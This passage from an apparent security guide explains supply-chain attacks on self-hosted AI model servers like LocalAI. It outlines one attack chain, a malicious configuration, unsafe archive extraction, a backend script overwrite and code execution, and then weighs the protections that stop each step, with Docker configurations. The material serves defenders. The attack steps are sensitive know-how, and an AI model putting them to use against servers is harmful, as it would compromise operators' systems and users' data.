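Removal also distorts the counts, because a scan on a single day finds only what the hub has not yet deleted. Hugging Face disabled JFrog's 13 repositories on 24 November, two days before Malspark's scan, so Malspark could not have found them. A hub that removes malware quickly will look cleaner in such a scan than one that leaves it online, even if attackers upload the same amount to both.

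Researchers could make a better estimate if they published lists of the malicious models they found. They could then compare the lists the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by marking and releasing one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose one scanner finds 20 malicious models, another finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. The second scanner found half of the first one's models, so if the scanners work independently, it probably found about half of all malicious models, which would put the total at about 60.

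Scanners often look for the same signs and miss the same attacks. Their lists then overlap more than they would by chance, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also requires both scanners to use the same definition and search the same repositories at the same time, which the 2026 projects did not do.

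## Which protections stop which step of an attack?

Operators can choose protections by following one attack through a server and seeing where each protection would stop it. Nobody knows how many malicious models are online, so the odds of an attack can't guide the choice. The example server has the flaws of LocalAI 2.17.1, runs as root in a container, requires no login and can write to both its model folder and its backend folder.

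1. **Request:** an attacker asks the server to install a model configuration from the attacker's website.
2. **Extraction:** the server downloads an archive listed in the configuration and unpacks it, and a link in the archive causes a file to land outside the model folder.
3. **Overwrite:** that file replaces the start script of an installed backend.
4. **Load:** someone requests a model that uses the backend, and the server runs the attacker's script.

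Safe extraction code would stop this attack, but operators usually depend on the developers to write it. Operators can set up the protections below themselves, and these also help against flaws that nobody has found yet.

### Before the server unpacks anything

Requiring a login for management functions stops a stranger from installing a malicious configuration. It doesn't help if an administrator installs the same configuration because it looks useful, or if the attacker has stolen a key. LocalAI's shared keys carry administrator rights, so an attacker who copies one from a chat application's settings gains those rights. An operator can also put the server behind a proxy that forwards only the paths for querying models. The proxy should list the paths it allows, because a list of blocked paths could easily have missed the alternative ones that older LocalAI versions left open. The main added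 work is managing accounts and keys, including removing them when people leave.

A firewall can restrict which addresses the server contacts. The attacker's request still arrives, but the server can't fetch the archive from the attacker's website. If the firewall allows a public hub, the attacker can put the archive there instead, so the strongest rule allows only one internal store. Unlike an address check in the server's own code, a firewall also restricts the backends and any malicious code that runs. It should also block connections to other internal machines, or the server could still send them forged requests.

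The drawback is that functions relying on the internet stop working. Newer builds of LocalAI read their list of backends from an online library, and according to LocalAI, listing the backends fails with an error if the server can't fetch the list. The operator then has to host a list internally or install backends another way.

An operator can reject the archive before anything unpacks it by keeping an independent record of approved digests that the attacker can't change. A separate program has to check the archive against this record, because LocalAI compares a download with the digest in its configuration, which the attacker supplies in this attack. Someone also has to approve every new version, and the check will accept a harmful file that a reviewer approved by mistake.

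### Between the download and the backend

LocalAI downloads files, unpacks them and starts backends under one account, so a flaw in unpacking can affect everything that account can write to. An operator can move downloading and unpacking to a separate process with its own account and a staging folder. Another small program then checks the unpacked files and copies the expected ones into the model folder, which the server can only read. A badly unpacked archive may still put a file in the wrong place, but only where the download account can write, and that account can't write to the backends.

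A malicious model can still get through if it consists of ordinary, expected files. The program that copies the files also needs its own careful path checks. This protection takes the most work to set up because the operator has to write or adapt scripts. Administrators also can no longer install models from the web interface.

Making the backend folders read-only stops an archive from overwriting a backend. For LocalAI, this has to include the user-managed folder, which takes priority over the system one. The archive could still damage other models or settings, and code bundled with a model could still run when the model loads. The operator then has to upgrade backends through a package manager or a new container image. LocalAI's switch for disabling backend installation is useful here because the server then rejects installations instead of failing partway through.

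Running the server under an unprivileged account doesn't stop this attack by itself, because a server that installs its own backends must be able to write to their folder. But the account does prevent an attacker from changing system files, which researchers did in the Probllama attack on Ollama. Setting it up is usually a one-time job of changing folder ownership and giving the account access to the graphics processor.

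### When the attacker's code runs

The last protection limits the damage if all the others fail. The operator runs each backend in an isolated process without access to the internet, passwords, cloud credentials or other users' files. The attacker's script still runs, but it can reach little worth stealing and has no direct way to send data out. Isolation also helps against attacks that use code contained in the model itself, which don't need the request, archive or overwrite steps.

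Isolation can't hide users' questions from a malicious backend, because the backend needs them to produce answers. The backend could also change those answers. If the attacker can query the model, the backend could include other users' questions in its replies to the attacker. Clearing the backend's memory between users would limit this leak, but it would mean reloading the model each time, which is rarely practical for a large model.

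LocalAI communicates with its backends over gRPC or HTTP, so an isolated backend needs one connection to the main server. An isolated backend that downloads missing files during loading will fail until the operator supplies them. In LocalAI's distributed mode, worker machines run the models and the main server has no backends. This could let an operator keep management passwords off the machines that open untrusted files, although the workers would still need their own network rules.

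| Protection | Step it stops | What still gets through | Cost to the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login for management functions | Request from a stranger | Stolen keys, and malicious models that an administrator installs | Managing accounts and keys |
| Restricted outbound connections | Download from an address that is not allowed | Files on an allowed hub | Maintaining the rules and hosting lists internally |
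| Approved digests in an independent record | Extraction, because the file fails the check first | Harmful files that someone approved | A review for every new version |
| Separate download process with a staging folder | Overwrite | Harmful models made of expected files | Writing and maintaining scripts |
| Read-only backend folders | Overwrite | Changes to models and settings, and code in models | Upgrading backends separately |
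| Unprivileged account | Overwrite of system files, but not of backends the account can write to | Anything the account is allowed to do | Setting up ownership and hardware access |
| Isolated loading | None, but it limits the damage after loading | Changed answers and access to users' questions | Compatibility problems and more processes to run |

These assessments are based on reasoning about how operating systems and networks work, not on measurements of how many attacks each protection has stopped.

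For a server whose models rarely change, a login and read-only backend folders are the best first protections. Each interrupts a different step of this attack, and both take little effort. Isolated loading should come next if administrators install models from publishers they don't know, because a login and read-only folders can't stop a harmful model that an administrator has chosen.

Protections are also less independent than they look, because one mistake can disable several at once. If two protections each failed one time in ten for unrelated reasons, both would fail only one time in a hundred, but a shared cause would make that more likely. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude from the research on language model security that defences aimed at single points rarely combine well, and containers are a good example.

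### Why a container may not help

A container gives a program its own view of the disk and network, which makes it harder for the program to affect the rest of the machine. But every step of the example attack happens inside one container, so the attacker can replace a backend, read users' questions or use any passwords the server holds without escaping from it.

If the server runs as root in the container, ordinary file permissions don't restrict it, so marking `run.sh` as read-only has no effect. Some systems map root in the container to an unprivileged account on the host, which protects the host but still lets the server overwrite its own backends. Mounting the backend folder read-only works better because the operating system then blocks writes even from root. This fails only if the operator has also allowed the container to change its mounts.

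Containers usually store models in a volume, storage that remains when the operator deletes the container. If one writable volume holds both models and backends, unsafely unpacking a model archive can write a file among the backends without writing outside the volume. Using two separate volumes is no safer if the server can write to both.

A volume can also preserve the attack, because creating a new container from the original image restores the files in the image but not a backend that the attacker changed in the volume. Operators sometimes share one volume between several servers to avoid storing multiple copies of large models. If those servers also run backends from the volume, an attacker who controls a server with write access can replace the backends that all of them run.

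A safer configuration for Docker, a common container program, might look like this:

```yaml
services:
  model-server:
    image: <server image>@sha256:<digest>
    user: "10001:10001"
    read_only: true
    cap_drop: [ALL]
    security_opt: ["no-new-privileges:true"]
    tmpfs: [/tmp]
    volumes:
      - /srv/models:/models:ro
      - /srv/backends:/backends:ro
    environment:
      LOCALAI_DISABLE_BACKEND_INSTALL: "1"
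    networks: [models-only]
networks:
  models-only:
    internal: true
```

The `user` line runs the server under an ordinary account, and `cap_drop` removes special privileges that the server doesn't need. With `read_only` and the two `:ro` endings, the server can write only to temporary storage. The internal network has no route to the internet, so users reach the server through a proxy connected to both networks. Some servers need another writable folder, such as one for generated images, and it should contain no programs.

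Two commands check the most important settings:

```sh
docker compose exec model-server id -u                        # 0 means root
docker compose exec model-server touch /backends/write-test   # should fail
```

If the second command succeeds, it leaves an empty file to delete, and the backend folder is still writable.

This configuration doesn't guarantee that code stays in the container. One version of the fake Qwen2 models could escape it and take over the host machine. For models that run a stranger's code, a separate virtual machine or computer is safer because it doesn't share the host's kernel.

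### What official guidance recommends

The most detailed official guidance comes from the cyber agencies of eight countries. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) published the original in October, and seven more agencies joined a revision in March 2026, which New Zealand's agency (NCSC-NZ) published as *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*. The guidance recommends that organisations treat everything from the web as untrusted, check models when they retrieve them, keep a registry of the versions they have tested and approved, and give software only the permissions it needs.

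MLex's *Seven national cybersecurity agencies revise Australian AI supply-chain risk guidelines* (2026) reports that the revision added advice to quarantine and test training data from outside sources before use. The agencies suggest keeping the data on isolated systems and moving it to internal ones only after basic security checks. This advice applies just as well to a downloaded model.

*LLM03:2025 Supply Chain*, from the security foundation OWASP, focuses on where a model comes from. It recommends verifiable sources, signatures, file digests and a signed inventory. It acknowledges that published models have no strong assurances of origin, so its advice to use only verifiable sources is hard to follow. None of its ten measures covers unpacking archives, protecting backends or choosing which account the server runs under, so a company could follow them all and still be vulnerable to the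 example attack.

Help Net Security's *CISA lays out new guidance for using open-source software* (2026) reports that the US agency CISA's 2026 guide asks federal agencies to find out how a model's developers trained it. If they can't, they should treat the model like proprietary software of uncertain origin and apply stricter controls. Many open models come without their training data, so the stricter controls probably apply to most of what a model server downloads. According to *Open Source Code Just as Secure as Proprietary Software*, CISA also wants agencies to ask whether a project's default configuration is secure. A LocalAI server without a login would fail that check, as TorchServe's default configuration did in 2023.

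#### How much of this has anyone measured?

None of this guidance includes figures for how many attacks the protections prevent. The case studies in the eight-country document describe attacks and data leaks, but none describes an organisation that fared better because it had a particular protection. The agencies admit that the effectiveness of security tools for AI "can be hard to verify", and they leave each organisation to set its own priorities.

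In Unit 42's tests, similar code gained less access on Google's cloud service, which confined it to a restricted container, than on Microsoft's. This is some evidence for restricting the permissions of a model's process, but the comparison covers only two services, which also differed in other ways.

Researchers could test the seven protections by running a harmless version of the example attack on one server with every combination of them. That would take 2⁷ = 128 runs, few enough to automate. The results would show which combinations stop the attack, but not how often operators misconfigure the protections or how quickly attackers find another route.

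The lack of measurements matters more for some protections than for others. An operator can check in seconds whether a folder is writable, but the value of human review depends on how often reviewers miss something, which nobody has measured for models.

### An internal store of approved models

An organisation with several model servers can combine most of these protections by importing each model once and letting its production servers read only the approved copy. A useful design comes from the *Dependency Track* of SLSA, a framework for securing software supply chains. The track is a working draft that draws on an earlier OpenSSF framework. It covers the packages that developers use to build software, so it applies to models only by analogy.

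A workable process has seven steps:

1. Choose the publisher's account and an exact commit.
2. Download the model once, in a temporary environment without passwords or access to the internal network.
3. Inspect the file list, unpack any archives safely, scan the files and read any custom code.
4. Load the model without a network connection and test its answers.
5. Record the digest of every approved file.
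6. Copy the approved files to an internal store that production servers can read but not change.
7. Have each server compare the files with the record before loading them.

Loading a model without network access helps to find hidden dependencies. SLSA requires organisations to import a package's dependencies through the same controlled path as the package itself. Models can have dependencies too, such as a separate repository of custom code. If the model loads only with internet access, something is missing from the import.

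The record could look like this:

```yaml
model: AIOrg/Translator_v1
commit: <commit identifier>
imported: <date>
files:
  - name: model.safetensors
    sha256: <digest>
checks:
  custom_code: none
  malware_scan: passed
  offline_load: passed
publisher_signature: unavailable
approved_by: [<first reviewer>, <second reviewer>]
```

SLSA's *Dependency Provenance* defines a signed format for this kind of record, which also identifies the system that admitted the file. Any process that runs downloaded code must not have access to the signing key. SLSA cites the Shai Hulud attacks on npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, in which malicious packages stole credentials during installation. A model's custom code could similarly steal the signing key during the trial load and use it to sign the model's approval. SLSA also recommends importing each item in isolation, so that a malicious one can't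 alter the next.

Servers need network rules that block every source except the store, as well as configuration that tells them to use it. SLSA's middle level requires the configuration, and its highest level also requires the network rules. The rules are important for LocalAI because an installation request can contain any web address, whatever galleries the operator has configured. With the rules in place, a request to install from outside the store fails.

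Backends need the same process. LocalAI accepts private galleries and registries that require a password. An organisation can also add its own backend library, from which the Add-ons page installs images by digest. The operator can keep update checks on in a separate test server and import new versions from there. LocalAI reports when each update check last succeeded. If the latest check failed, an empty list of updates doesn't show that the backends are up to date.

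#### Waiting before importing

Some organisations refuse new versions for a few days to give others time to discover problems. SLSA gives seven days as an example, which would have been long enough to catch several of the attacks described earlier. Hugging Face disabled the AI agent's fake models on the day they appeared, and a fake Qwen2 model was discovered after three days. But two other malicious models went unnoticed for more than eight months, and these examples include only attacks that were discovered.

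The waiting period should start when the exact version appears on the hub, since the attacker behind the Mir2k models added the harmful instructions days after uploading the files. The date in a Git commit isn't reliable because the commit's author can set it. Urgent security fixes need an exception, or the wait will keep vulnerable software in use.

#### What the store costs

If reviewing and importing a model takes three hours, an organisation that adds 20 models a year will spend 60 hours a year on this work. At 27 gigabytes each, those models need about 540 gigabytes of storage before backups. This is manageable for a company that depends on its servers, but people will look for ways around the process if approvals take weeks.

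The store also keeps servers working when a public source becomes unavailable. KubeDojo's *Supply Chain Defense Guide*, a community teaching page, describes how Python's public package index quarantined LiteLLM after a malicious release. The index blocked every version, so even projects pinned to a safe version could no longer be built unless they had their own copy.

An internal copy of a malicious model remains after a hub deletes the original, so someone has to follow security warnings and compare them with the internal store's records. Those records should also list the servers that use each model. The store is itself an attractive target, because anyone who can change both its files and its records can reach every production server. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) recommends restricting access to model weights to a few privileged users under two-person control, and the same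 rule would suit approvals.

### One person with one machine

A hobbyist doesn't need an import machine, signed records or a second reviewer. SLSA's example for a solo project is to download everything from one registry and keep a log. A text file listing each model's account, commit and digest serves much the same purpose, and waiting a week before trying a new model takes no extra work.

Secrets matter more on a personal computer than on a dedicated server, because the account that runs the model server may also hold saved passwords, private photographs and a cryptocurrency wallet. The most useful step is therefore to run the server under a separate account, or in a container that can access only its own folders. The server should accept connections only from the same machine, but it should still require a key, because a web page in the browser may be able to send it requests.

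Hobbyists can reduce the risk further by downloading models themselves, choosing GGUF or safetensors files and leaving custom code off. They can then try each new model without a network:

```sh
docker run --rm --name trial --network none --user 10001:10001 \
  --cap-drop ALL --read-only --tmpfs /tmp \
  -v /srv/new-model:/models:ro -v /srv/backends:/backends:ro \
  <server image>
```

The account in the command must be able to read the folders, and using a graphics processor requires another option. Since the container has no network, the user has to send test questions from inside it with `docker exec`. If the model fails to load, the error message may show what it was trying to download and from where.
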